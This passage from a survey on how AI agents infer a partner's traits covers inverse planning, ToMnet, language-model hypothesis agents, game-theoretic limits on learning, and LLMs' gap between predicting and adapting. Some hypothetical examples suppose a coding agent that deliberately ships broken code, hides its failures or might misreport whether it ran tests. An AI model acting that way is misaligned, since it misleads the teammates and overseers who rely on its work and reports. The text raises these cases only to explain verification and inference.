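Inverse planning can also infer something closer to a trait than the woman's destination. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way. A partner whose actions suggest a goal of helping in situation after situation is warm in the sense used here. The parameter *β* is close to competence, because it measures how consistently actions serve a goal. Baker and colleagues fitted a single value to their data, but an agent could in principle estimate one for each partner.

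Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, used inverse planning to coordinate cooks in kitchens based on Overcooked. In their method, Bayesian delegation, each cook estimates who is doing what without communicating. If two cooks could each chop a tomato or a lettuce, they split the jobs in two of the four possible allocations and work on the same job in the other two. A cook starts by ruling out jobs that nobody can begin yet and favouring those that would take less time. At every step, it raises the probability of allocations that would explain everyone's latest moves. It then picks the most probable allocation and plans its own part.

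Wang and colleagues compared this with four simpler agents. The table gives the average number of steps two cooks needed to finish a recipe, with a limit of 100.

| Agent | Paired with a copy of itself | Paired with other kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian delegation | 35.3 | 48.3 |
| Same, but with equal starting probabilities | 50.4 | 48.8 |
| Same, but without updating | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a job | 71.6 | 62.5 |
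| Ignores what the other cook is doing | 71.1 | 63.4 |

Watching the partner and updating saved only about two steps on average. With unfamiliar partners, the top three agents were so close that the differences could be due to chance. When copies of the same agent worked together, sensible starting assumptions helped far more than updating, as did being able to consider working on the same job. Updating mattered in some kitchens, though. When a counter separated the cooks and they could assemble a salad in three different orders, agents that never updated often got stuck, with one holding the plate, the other the lettuce, and neither putting anything down.

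Bayesian delegation also resets its probabilities whenever the cooks finish a job or a new one becomes possible. Even if a cook has fetched the plates every time so far, that habit doesn't raise the probability the agent assigns to the cook fetching them again. To infer a trait, the agent would have to keep some of its evidence from one job to the next.

### Learned representations

Types and goals both require somebody to list the possibilities in advance. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a neural network to discover for itself how agents differ. Their system, ToMnet, has three parts:

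- The character net reads an agent's past episodes, turns each into a short list of numbers (a vector) and adds these up.
- The mental-state net reads the current episode so far, together with the character vector, and produces a second vector.
- The prediction net takes both vectors and the current situation, and outputs probabilities for the agent's next action and for which objects it will pick up.

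This design separates traits from temporary states, since the character vector comes from earlier episodes while the mental-state vector depends on the current one. ToMnet has no predefined list of characters. Training rewards only accurate predictions, so the character vector comes to encode whatever in an agent's past behaviour helps predict what it will do next.

Rabinowitz and colleagues showed what the training contributes with a simple experiment. They created agents that chose among five actions (four directions and staying put) with fixed probabilities. In one population, almost every agent had a single favourite action, while in another the choices were much more mixed. They trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each population, then showed it a new agent's past moves and had it predict the next one.

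Suppose the new agent has moved left once. The exact Bayesian probability that it will move left again is about 0.96 if it comes from the population with strong favourites, but only 0.25 if it comes from the mixed population, barely above the 0.20 expected before any observation. After five moves to the left, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40. ToMnet's predictions came close to such exact values, so it had learned how much to infer from a single action in a given population. However, a ToMnet trained on one population made worse predictions about the other, while one trained on a mixture of the two learned to infer an agent's population as well as its individual tendencies.

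In later experiments, ToMnet inferred the goals of more capable agents and predicted that agents with limited sight would act on false beliefs. But all these agents moved alone in small grid worlds, and ToMnet only observed them. The experiments show that a network can learn to characterise unfamiliar agents from little evidence, but not whether this would help it work with them.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a successor, Trait-ToM, which replaces the vectors with fast weights, meaning network connections that change quickly as it observes an agent. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that infers its teammates' types while also acting itself, in teams whose members come and go without warning. Ordinary neural networks take an input of fixed size, so the agent uses graph neural networks,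 which can handle any number of teammates. One component infers a type for each teammate as a vector, another predicts what the teammates will do, and a third estimates the value of each combination of actions. The agent uses all three to choose its own action.

This agent earned significantly more reward than agents trained with other reinforcement-learning methods, even when teammates came and went in patterns it had not seen in training. Rahman and colleagues credit the graph networks and the component that values combinations of actions, so the result is little evidence of how much the type vectors contributed. They also tested versions for agents that cannot see the whole environment. One family of methods tracked out-of-sight teammates best, but a different method earned the most reward because it represented the surroundings and the teammates' actions more accurately.

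### Hypotheses in plain language

A language model can write its own descriptions of a partner. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent around this ability. It keeps several written hypotheses about each partner, such as "always plays rock", and scores them by how well they predict the partner's behaviour. In the matrix games, it does the following after each encounter:

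1. It works out what the partner just did. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the partner's choice is hidden, so the model infers it from its own choice and the reward.
2. It compares this with what each hypothesis had predicted and updates the scores.
3. If no hypothesis has a score of at least 0.7, the model writes a new one. Its prompt contains the history and up to five of the best earlier hypotheses, so that it can improve on them.
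4. It predicts the partner's next move from the hypotheses and chooses its own move to suit.

The score *V* follows a rule from research on animal learning:

*V* ← *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. A new hypothesis starts with a score of 0, which rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76 over four correct predictions in a row. Once the score passes 0.7, the agent relies on that hypothesis and stops writing new ones. One wrong prediction at that point cuts the score to 0.23, and the agent resumes its search. Over a long game, a hypothesis has to be right about 85% of the time for its score to average 0.7.

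Cross and colleagues present this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, but the scores are not probabilities. The agent also plans around a single hypothesis, whereas Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's agent averages over all its types. However, the set of hypotheses can grow during the game. If "always plays rock" starts to fail, the model might replace it with "plays whatever would have beaten my last move", even if no designer had thought of such a partner.

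Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. The agent ran on a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and was not told which partners it would meet. The most useful comparison is with PlanReAct, an agent that plans the same way but has no module for forming and testing hypotheses. The table shows rewards averaged over the scenarios in each game, with five episodes per scenario.

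| Game | Scenarios | With hypotheses | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, two players | 9 | 44.9 | 12.8 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors, eight players | 8 | 14.3 | −2.2 |
| Cooking with one partner | 3 | 518 | 384 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 40.8 | 37.8 |

The hypotheses helped most in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the right move depends entirely on what the opponent will do. Against an opponent that always played scissors, the agent earned 63.8 with hypotheses and 14.4 without. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat does well against many partners, they made little difference on average, but they helped with some partners and hurt with others. Against a tit-for-tat partner, the agent earned 52.5 with hypotheses and 42.2 without, because it cooperated more steadily and forgave enough to avoid cycles of retaliation. Against a partner that cooperated for a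 while and then turned to defection, it earned 20.9 with hypotheses and 24.9 without, possibly because of the same forgiveness.

The cooking result is harder to interpret. The largest gain came with a skilled partner (628 against 403), which is consistent with the agent recognising a competent teammate and using it well. But in this game Cross and colleagues also gave their agent a step for reflecting on failed actions, which their description of PlanReAct does not include, so some of the gain may come from that step.

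They also removed parts of the module separately in two-player Rock-Paper-Scissors. Splitting the reasoning about the opponent into separate prompts worked better than putting it all into one. Scoring the hypotheses improved on both, and the versions with scoring earned a reward of more than 10 in every scenario, whether or not the model could refine earlier hypotheses. Refinement helped most against an opponent that always played the move that would have beaten the agent's last one. Without scoring, GPT-4 sometimes guessed an opponent's strategy, but not reliably. Keeping even a few old hypotheses was much better than keeping only the latest, but keeping more than three added little.

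Another version kept the scores and refinement but dropped the prompts about the opponent's strategy. It did well against opponents that adapted and poorly against those that always made the same choice. Against an opponent that always played rock, it produced long, general advice about watching for patterns and staying unpredictable, although playing paper every time would have won.

The agent performed significantly worse with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 than with GPT-4. A stronger model might find the right hypothesis with less help, or make better use of the help it gets. Running the full agent for 1,000 steps cost about $10, compared with $4 for PlanReAct. The full agent's more expensive episodes tended to go worse, because it makes fewer calls to the model once it has found a good hypothesis.

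### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Needed in advance | What people can read | With an unforeseen partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian types | A set of complete strategies | A probability for each named type | Falls back on the types that fit least badly |
| Inverse planning | A model of the task and a list of goals | A probability for each goal | Works if the partner pursues a listed goal fairly efficiently |
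| Learned vectors | Recorded behaviour of many agents | Very little, as the vector is only numbers | Works if the partner resembles those in training |
| Written hypotheses | A capable language model and the rules of the game | A sentence and its record of predictions | Can write a new hypothesis, if the model thinks of the right one |

All four can reach a conclusion after a few observations, because most of the work happens beforehand. The number they need depends on how much the candidate descriptions differ in the actions they predict. In the example above, one cooperative move raised the probability of "warm" to 0.85. If the warm type had cooperated 55% of the time and the cold one 45%, the same move would have raised it to only 0.55.

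Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tried to prepare their agent for partners outside its set of types by adding "conceptual types", which specify only which situations a partner treats as similar. The agent fills in the behaviour from what the partner has done in similar situations before. With only its ordinary types, none of which matched its partners exactly, the agent was already more than twice as efficient as three rival learning methods in a simulated foraging game. Adding conceptual types brought no significant improvement, but this was an easy test because the unfamiliar partners happened to behave much like types already in the set.

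Written hypotheses are practical for language-model agents because they fit directly into the agent's input text. A simpler option is to have the model rate its partner's traits directly, as Abdurahman and colleagues did. Either way, the agent needs specific wording to check its view against events. "Selfish" is compatible with almost any single move, since a selfish partner may cooperate while it benefits from doing so. A more testable prediction is that the partner "will defect in the last round, whatever I do", which would be wrong if the partner cooperated in that round.

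## What actions cannot reveal

An agent can correct its view of a partner when the partner's actions contradict that view. But two very different views sometimes predict the same actions, and then the agent cannot tell which is right by recording more actions or using a better model. It needs an extra assumption or a different kind of observation.

### Intention and ability

Suppose an agent tries to hunt stag with a partner every day and learns only whether they caught one. An eager partner joins the hunt 85% of the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts. A skilled partner joins 50% of the time and succeeds in 85% of its attempts. Either way, they catch a stag on 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5% of days, so the agent could hunt for years without finding out which partner it has.

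In the Stag Hunt that Abdurahman and colleagues used, an agent that hunts stag gets 5 if its partner also hunts stag and succeeds, and 0 otherwise. It always gets 2 for hunting hare. An eager partner that joins on 85% of days and succeeds in 50% of its attempts has the same overall success rate, 42.5%, as a skilled partner that joins on 50% of days and succeeds in 85% of its attempts. Hunting stag therefore yields 5 × 0.425 = 2.125 on average with either partner, so the agent can tell that stag is slightly better without knowing which kind of partner it has. The difference matters once the agent can reduce the failures. Persuading the partner to join every day would raise the success rate to 85% if the partner is skilled, but only to 50% if it is eager. Equipment that made every attempt succeed would raise it to 85% if the partner is eager, but only to 50% if it is skilled.

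An agent can tell the skilled partner from the eager one if it sees the partner's choices separately from the results, as the agents in the experiment could. Seeing the partner's payoffs would also be enough, because a partner that hunts hare successfully gets 2. If each partner is equally good at both kinds of hunting, this would happen on 42.5% of days with the skilled partner and 7.5% with the eager one.

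Even then, the agent has to assume that a partner that chooses to hunt stag wants to catch one. A partner that joined the hunt and deliberately scared the stag away would leave the same record as a clumsy partner.

### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the agent's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

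It might seem that an observer could rule out such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that contrived explanations are among the simplest. Consider a coding agent that keeps delivering code with bugs. All of these fit everything it does:

- It wants nothing and just behaves this way.
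- It wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, bugs included, and plans perfectly.
- It wants the opposite of what it does, and always picks the action it likes least.

Every explanation has to contain the agent's behaviour in some form, and these three explanations add only a few lines to it. The natural explanation, that the agent wants working code but tests too little, also has to specify which mistakes the agent makes and when. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes the natural explanation longer. They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the goal and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length. Here, the reversed explanation is that the agent wants broken code but is bad at producing it.

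The observer in the theorem can already predict everything, so the ambiguity about goals doesn't limit prediction. It causes problems when an agent acts on the goal it has inferred. For example, the agent should give better tools to a teammate that wants working code, but remove code access from one that wants bugs. Watching the partner in more environments doesn't resolve this ambiguity, although it can resolve some others about the goals of a perfectly rational agent.

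An assumption about the partner's goals or its mistakes does help. Inverse planning usually assumes that mistakes are random, which leads to wrong inferences if they are systematic. For example, a scheduling agent that always forgets time zones would appear to want its meetings at the wrong time. Some researchers have instead modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the biases and preferences together. Another option is to learn how the partner plans from tasks where its goal is known, and assume that it plans the same way elsewhere.

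People often agree about what somebody wants and what that person is doing wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. They also suggest remaining nearly agnostic about somebody's goals in some settings, because a wrong model of those goals can lead to disastrous decisions with high confidence. The buggy coder's teammate could supply a test runner and still review every change, which makes sense whether the bugs are accidental or deliberate.

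### When the true behaviour is not among the hypotheses

Bayesian updating moves probability between the types an agent starts with. Type-based methods assume, as Mirsky and colleagues note, that any new teammate behaves like one of those types. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied such an assumption when all the players are learning about each other. Their players repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs with Bayes' rule and plays a best reply to them. If each player's beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use, all the players eventually predict the course of play accurately. Play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others.

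This condition is known as the grain of truth, and a very small starting probability is enough to meet it. Suppose an agent gives its partner's true strategy a probability of one in a thousand. If that strategy predicts each move with certainty and the alternatives give each move a 50% chance, every move doubles the odds in its favour, and after ten moves it is the most likely explanation. A starting probability of zero stays at zero however many moves the agent sees.

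The theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players can also stay wrong about what the others would do in situations that never arise. And the theorem doesn't explain how the players' beliefs come to contain a grain of truth.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed why they may not have one. In his example, Matching Pennies, two players, Ann and Bob, each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each believes that the other either always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses the coin every round. One optimal plan is to watch the first round and then exploit what it reveals. Ann copies Bob's first move for the rest of the game, and Bob keeps showing the opposite of Ann's first move.

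Suppose Ann opens with heads and Bob with tails. From the second round on, both show tails and Ann wins every time. After two rounds, Bob has seen Ann show both heads and tails, so he is certain that she is tossing her coin. He will still be certain after she has shown tails twenty times in a row, because he has no other hypothesis left and never considered her real strategy, which is to watch first and then exploit. He also has no reason to change his play, since every reply to a coin-tosser is equally good.

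Bob could add that strategy to his list, but his best reply to the longer list would be even more complicated, and Ann might not have thought of it. Nachbar proved that this problem is general for sets of strategies that don't favour a particular outcome. Such a set must, for example, treat both players alike and include trivial variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. No beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in such a set and also find their own best replies in it. The theorem covers games in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the others, provided the players care little enough about the future. In Matching Pennies and the Battle of the Sexes, it holds however patient they are. It doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always better within a round. The theorem shows only that failure to learn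 cannot be ruled out, so failure may still be unlikely.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion for a narrower set of games, and it applies to any method of learning from actions. In their version of Matching Pennies, the players win ice cream, milkshakes, coke or chips instead of money, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. The argument is easiest to follow for players who think only about the next round:

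1. If Ann is sure enough about Bob's next move to prefer tails, she will certainly show tails.
2. If Bob predicts this, he will show heads, which makes Ann's prediction wrong. So they can both predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random.
3. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to it.
4. After any given history, that would take an exact coincidence between the player's prediction and its tastes, and the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

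So in every round at least one player predicts badly. Foster and Young extended this to players who plan ahead. They assume that the players are perfectly rational and have small private differences in payoffs, and that they play a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium involves random choice. Under these assumptions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. An outside observer may still find that play is regular on average. The proof depends on strict rationality, which rules out choosing randomly between two actions that are almost equally good.

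Teammates have better prospects of learning to predict each other. In Nachbar's proof, each of a player's strategies has an opposing strategy that keeps the player's payoff low forever, and the player must be able to learn to predict that opposing strategy. In many coordination games, an opponent that played this way would also hurt itself. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) therefore requires only that players be able to learn play that is optimal for both of them. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian learning can succeed in many coordination games if the players have suitable beliefs. The problem remains in Matching Pennies, where the opponent gains whenever the player loses.

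Shared interests do not guarantee success. If Ann and Bob both want their coins to match and keep the same three hypotheses, each may copy the other's first move from then on. If Ann opens with heads and Bob with tails, she then shows tails forever while he shows heads, and the coins never match. Nachbar remarks that real players would probably talk to each other, but he left out communication because he wanted to know what repeated play could achieve alone.

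### Testing a partner model

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so it cannot show that all of them are bad. An agent can detect this by separately testing whether its partner's moves look like what the favoured hypothesis would produce. A fair coin lands tails twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so Bob should reject the hypothesis that Ann is tossing one and look for a different explanation.

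In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, also by Foster and Young, players frequently test their hypotheses against their opponents' recent actions and replace any that fail. In 2015, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also proposed testing an agent's model of its partner against data. The scores that Cross and colleagues gave to written hypotheses are a simple test of this kind.

The agent has to choose a feature to test, such as the number of tails, because every exact sequence of twenty tosses is equally unlikely. Foster and Young give a ten-round record in which one player alternates between tails and heads every round. The record contains five of each, so the agent would miss the pattern by counting tails but could detect it by counting switches, because a fair coin switches every time in only one of 512 such records.

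Tests can also reject a correct model. At the common 5% threshold, this happens in about one test in twenty, so an agent that tests after every round needs a stricter threshold. No test can distinguish between explanations that predict the same actions, as with the coder that wants working code and the one that wants broken code.

### Teammates of the same type

An agent can identify its partner's type correctly and still learn the wrong way to work with it. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a study of two treatments for kidney stones. The table shows how many patients recovered.

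| Patients | Open surgery | Closed surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than closed surgery for both small and large kidney stones but worse overall, because surgeons used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An agent that treated all kidney-stone patients as a single type would learn to choose closed surgery, the worse option for both groups. It would make the same mistake with teammates it had grouped as a single type if it had mostly tried the better approach on the more difficult ones.

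More data of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. Giving each kind of patient the same weight under both treatments corrects it. Small stones make up 51% of cases, and with that weighting the recovery rates become 83% for open surgery and 78% for closed. Xing and colleagues built a similar correction into an agent's training and tested it in a game where two predators had to catch prey together. One policy was best with every teammate, but they skewed the training so that teammates suited to another policy appeared more often. Agents trained with four existing methods often chose the wrong policy, while the corrected agent kept choosing the right one. Watching the teammate for 15 steps instead of 5 improved most of the existing methods by about 10%, but they remained about 40% behind the corrected agent.

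The researchers designed this game to produce the problem, so it doesn't show how common it is in practice. The correction also works only if the agent knows which individual it is dealing with and nothing else distorts the comparison. If the hospital had not recorded the size of the stones, nobody could have corrected the figures.

Shared rewards can also make it hard to tell how reliable each agent is. Suppose a program works only if the modules from agents A and B both work, and it works 45% of the time. A might succeed 90% of the time and B 50%, or the reverse. Pairing each of them with a third agent, C, can settle this. If A and C succeed together 72% of the time, and B and C 40%, then A's own rate squared is 0.45 × 0.72 / 0.40 = 0.81, so A succeeds 90% of the time, B 50% and C 80%. This calculation assumes that each agent is equally reliable whoever it works with. Testing each module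 separately would avoid that assumption.

### The cost of finding out

An agent sees only how its partner responds to what the agent itself does. An agent that always cooperates, for example, cannot tell a partner that always cooperates from one that would retaliate forever after a single defection.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Abdurahman and colleagues, attempts to stay silent or betray can fail. An agent that stays silent gets −0.5 whether its partner also stays silent or tries to betray it and fails, so judging by its own payoffs, it could mistake an incompetent traitor for a loyal partner. If it betrays the partner instead, it gets 0 if the partner successfully stayed silent, −2 if the partner successfully betrayed it, and −5 if the partner failed at either. Betrayal is therefore much more informative, but a loyal and competent partner loses 10. The agents in the experiment did not face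 this choice because they also saw their partners' actions.

Probing can be worth its cost. Suppose two agents playing the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have both been defecting. One of them wonders whether its partner always defects or plays tit-for-tat and is merely copying it. It could find out by cooperating for two rounds. With Skyrms's payoffs, its totals for the remaining rounds would be:

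| Rounds left | Keep defecting | Probe, partner plays tit-for-tat | Probe, partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 28 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

With ten rounds left, probing is worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat is above 20%, but with three left, the chance must be above two thirds. An agent that never probes may keep defecting against a partner that would have cooperated.

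An agent can get some evidence more easily by watching how its partner treats others or, as Mirsky and colleagues mention, by learning from somebody who has worked with the partner before. It can also ask the partner. Xing and colleagues point to earlier work in which communication helped an agent identify its teammate's intentions, and suggest that it could also help with type confounding. But an answer is itself an action, and the agent can infer a goal from it only by assuming that the partner is honest and knows itself well. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, which described their own habits only moderately better than chance in tests by Song and colleagues. Questions about facts are safer because the answers can be checked. For example, a teammate that asks a coder whether it ran the tests can compare the answer with the harness's log.

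## From a trait estimate to a plan

An estimate of a partner's traits is useful only if it could change the agent's best action. For example, learning which coder is careless doesn't help a tester that checks every module anyway, but a tester with time for only half the modules can start with that coder's work.

### What an estimate is worth

Abdurahman and colleagues used versions of the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma in which a partner's action can fail, so we can calculate when each trait matters. A partner's warmth, *w*, is the probability that it chooses the cooperative action, and its competence, *c*, is the probability that its action succeeds. The partners were scripts with fixed *w* and *c*, so the agent's behaviour couldn't change these probabilities.

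In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag yields 5*wc* on average and hunting hare always yields 2, so the agent should hunt stag when *wc* is above 0.4. If the agent knows that its partner's competence is below 0.4, it has no reason to study the partner's warmth, because even a partner that always joined the hunt would fail too often.

The table gives the agent's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the selfish action is to testify.

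| Partner's action | Probability | Agent testifies | Agent stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent and succeeds | *wc* | 0 | −0.5 |
| Testifies and succeeds | (1 − *w*)*c* | −2 | −10 |
| Fails at either | 1 − *c* | −5 | −0.5 |

The average payoff is −2(1 − *w*)*c* − 5(1 − *c*) for testifying and −0.5 − 9.5(1 − *w*)*c* for staying silent. Testifying is therefore better when *c*(12.5 − 7.5*w*) is more than 4.5. If the partner never cooperates, testifying is better when its competence is above 0.36. If the partner always cooperates, the threshold is 0.9. Between those two levels, the best reply depends on the partner's warmth.

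Loyalty never changed the best reply at the values in the experiment, where each trait was either 0 or 1, or 0.15 or 0.85 in a noisier version. With *c* at 0.85, staying silent would be better only if *w* were above 0.96. An agent therefore did best to testify against every competent partner, even a loyal one, and to stay silent with every incompetent one. An agent whose partner fails loses 5 if it testified but only 0.5 if it stayed silent.

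Warmth can still help an agent that doesn't know its partner's competence. Suppose the four noisy partners are equally likely, and the agent plays the best reply to whatever it knows. Its average payoff per round would be:

| The agent knows | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 2.00 | −2.88 |
| Warmth only | 2.06 | −2.28 |
| Competence only | 2.06 | −1.41 |
| Both traits | 2.40 | −1.41 |

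In the Stag Hunt, knowing only a partner's warmth or only its competence is almost worthless, because the partner may have one trait and lack the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing warmth is worth about 0.6 per round by itself but nothing once the agent knows competence, so an agent with little time should study only competence.

A model can also play well against a partner it has misidentified. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five kinds of scripted partner. When the partner moved at random, the model recognised this only 26% of the time, yet it gave the best action an average probability of 0.87. Constant defection is the best reply to a random partner, to one that always cooperates and to one that always defects,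 so confusing these three does not change the best action.

An agent that mistakes tit-for-tat for a partner that always defects misses the gains from mutual cooperation, because tit-for-tat would have cooperated in return. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model had misidentified its partner by the end of its reasoning. The error became more common as mutual defection filled the ten rounds of history the model could see.

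### Where estimates enter a plan

In ordinary teamwork, an agent can use a trait estimate to decide who does a job, what to check, whom to ask and when to give up on a plan. Each of these decisions has a threshold like the ones in the games.

Suppose coder A succeeds at 95% of easy jobs and 90% of hard ones, while coder B succeeds at 90% and 50%. A is better at both, but a team with one job of each kind should give A the hard one, which raises the expected number of successes from 1.45 to 1.8. To make this choice, the team only needs to know that B's success rate drops more than A's when the work gets harder, not the exact rates.

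Suppose a team is deciding whether to test a coder's module. Testing takes 2 minutes, and an undetected bug wastes 20 minutes, so testing saves time on average if the chance of a bug is above 10%. Raising the estimate of the coder's reliability from 50% to 80% doesn't change the decision, but raising it to 95% means the team can skip the test.

A coder's warmth affects how a teammate should check its work. If the coder is warm but error-prone, the teammate can ask which parts it is unsure about and test those. If the coder hides its failures, its answer is of little use and the teammate has to inspect the work itself. Abdurahman and colleagues intended a similar division in their trait profiles. Low competence should lead an agent to reassign or adjust tasks and to verify more, while low warmth should lead it to clarify the partner's intentions, supply missing information and discount what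 the partner says. Choosing whom to ask resembles the Stag Hunt, since a useful answer requires a teammate that both knows it and will share it.

An agent that gives up on a plan loses its unfinished work, so it shouldn't switch at every small rise in the chance that its partner is already doing the same job. Suppose finishing the current job is worth 10 points if the partner isn't doing it and nothing if the partner is, while switching to another job is worth 6 points either way. The agent should switch only once the chance of duplication exceeds 40%.

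### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

All of this assumes that an agent acts on what it believes. People usually do, so psychologists can test theory of mind by asking for a prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that relying on this method is unsafe with language models. They call the ability to predict a partner's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that behaviour functional theory of mind. They measure literal theory of mind by prediction accuracy and functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible play against that particular partner.

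Their simplest test was 100 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win scored 1 point and a loss scored −1, so random play has a regret of about 1 per round. The researchers asked each model for its predictions separately from its moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had played the best reply to those predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
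|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted rock correctly but still played close to randomly. Adding predictions to the prompt did not solve the problem. Mixtral had a regret of 0.64 when its prompt included predictions that were 92% accurate. Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 even when the researchers told it the partner's actual next move, and 0.15 when they also stressed that it should maximise its reward. The simple program had lower regret without this help.

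Riemer and colleagues also ran this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that result is little evidence about partner modelling. Defecting is the best reply to any partner that always makes the same move, so a model can't lose points in this game by ignoring its prediction. A model that does lose points may just be reluctant to defect. The researchers propose a measure that would screen out such cases, which is the regret from taking the best strategy against one randomly chosen partner and using it against another. This regret is 1 per round in their version of Rock-Paper-Scissors and would be zero in their Prisoner's Dilemma.

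The distilled DeepSeek model, which its developers had trained to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern and played better than its predictions would have allowed. Against partners that copied its previous move, it did very well in the Battle of the Sexes but poorly in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There it predicted 89% of the partner's moves, yet its regret was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program. A model can therefore predict well without adapting well, or the reverse.

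### Why the gap exists

Van Duijn and colleagues list three possible explanations. The models may lack the ability, they may have it but use it only when something prompts them to, or they may represent the partner's behaviour internally without reliably using that representation to choose actions.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found evidence of a weak link between a model's estimate of its opponent and how the model plays. They had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games with two actions, and trained simple programs to read each model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from its internal activity. In about 95% of games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model did. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, though it could have achieved nearly all of it by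 using its internal estimate.

When the researchers altered the internal estimate directly, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the choices much more, but didn't reliably raise the payoffs, partly because the models favoured whichever action was labelled "A". They often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when it was A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was B.

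These models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing. In the games that Das and Dube studied, the model could reason at length, and it tended to change its view of the partner before it changed its intended move. Rounds in which it ended with the right view of tit-for-tat also tended to end in cooperation. That model more often held a wrong belief about its partner than failed to act on the belief it had. Newer models also do better on the simplest games. Sobotka and colleagues report that the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini when it had two actions to choose from, but reopened with three.

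The gap might be larger in tasks that take many steps. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in simulated households where each agent knows different things, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. At the end of each run, the agents also answered questions about what their partners knew. For four of the models, the table shows the average percentage of runs in which they completed the task and the percentage in which they answered correctly.

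| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 / 27.5 | 6.7 / 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 / 27.5 | 4.2 / 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 3.3 / 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 / 34.2 | 5.0 / 52.5 |

None of the seven models completed any hard task in all three attempts, but on average they answered 45% of the questions correctly. However, an AI agent had written the hard tasks from examples that were mostly tasks earlier models had failed to complete. This selects for tasks that models fail but not for questions they get wrong, so it exaggerates the gap between acting and answering. On the standard tasks, the two Gemini models did better at acting than at answering.

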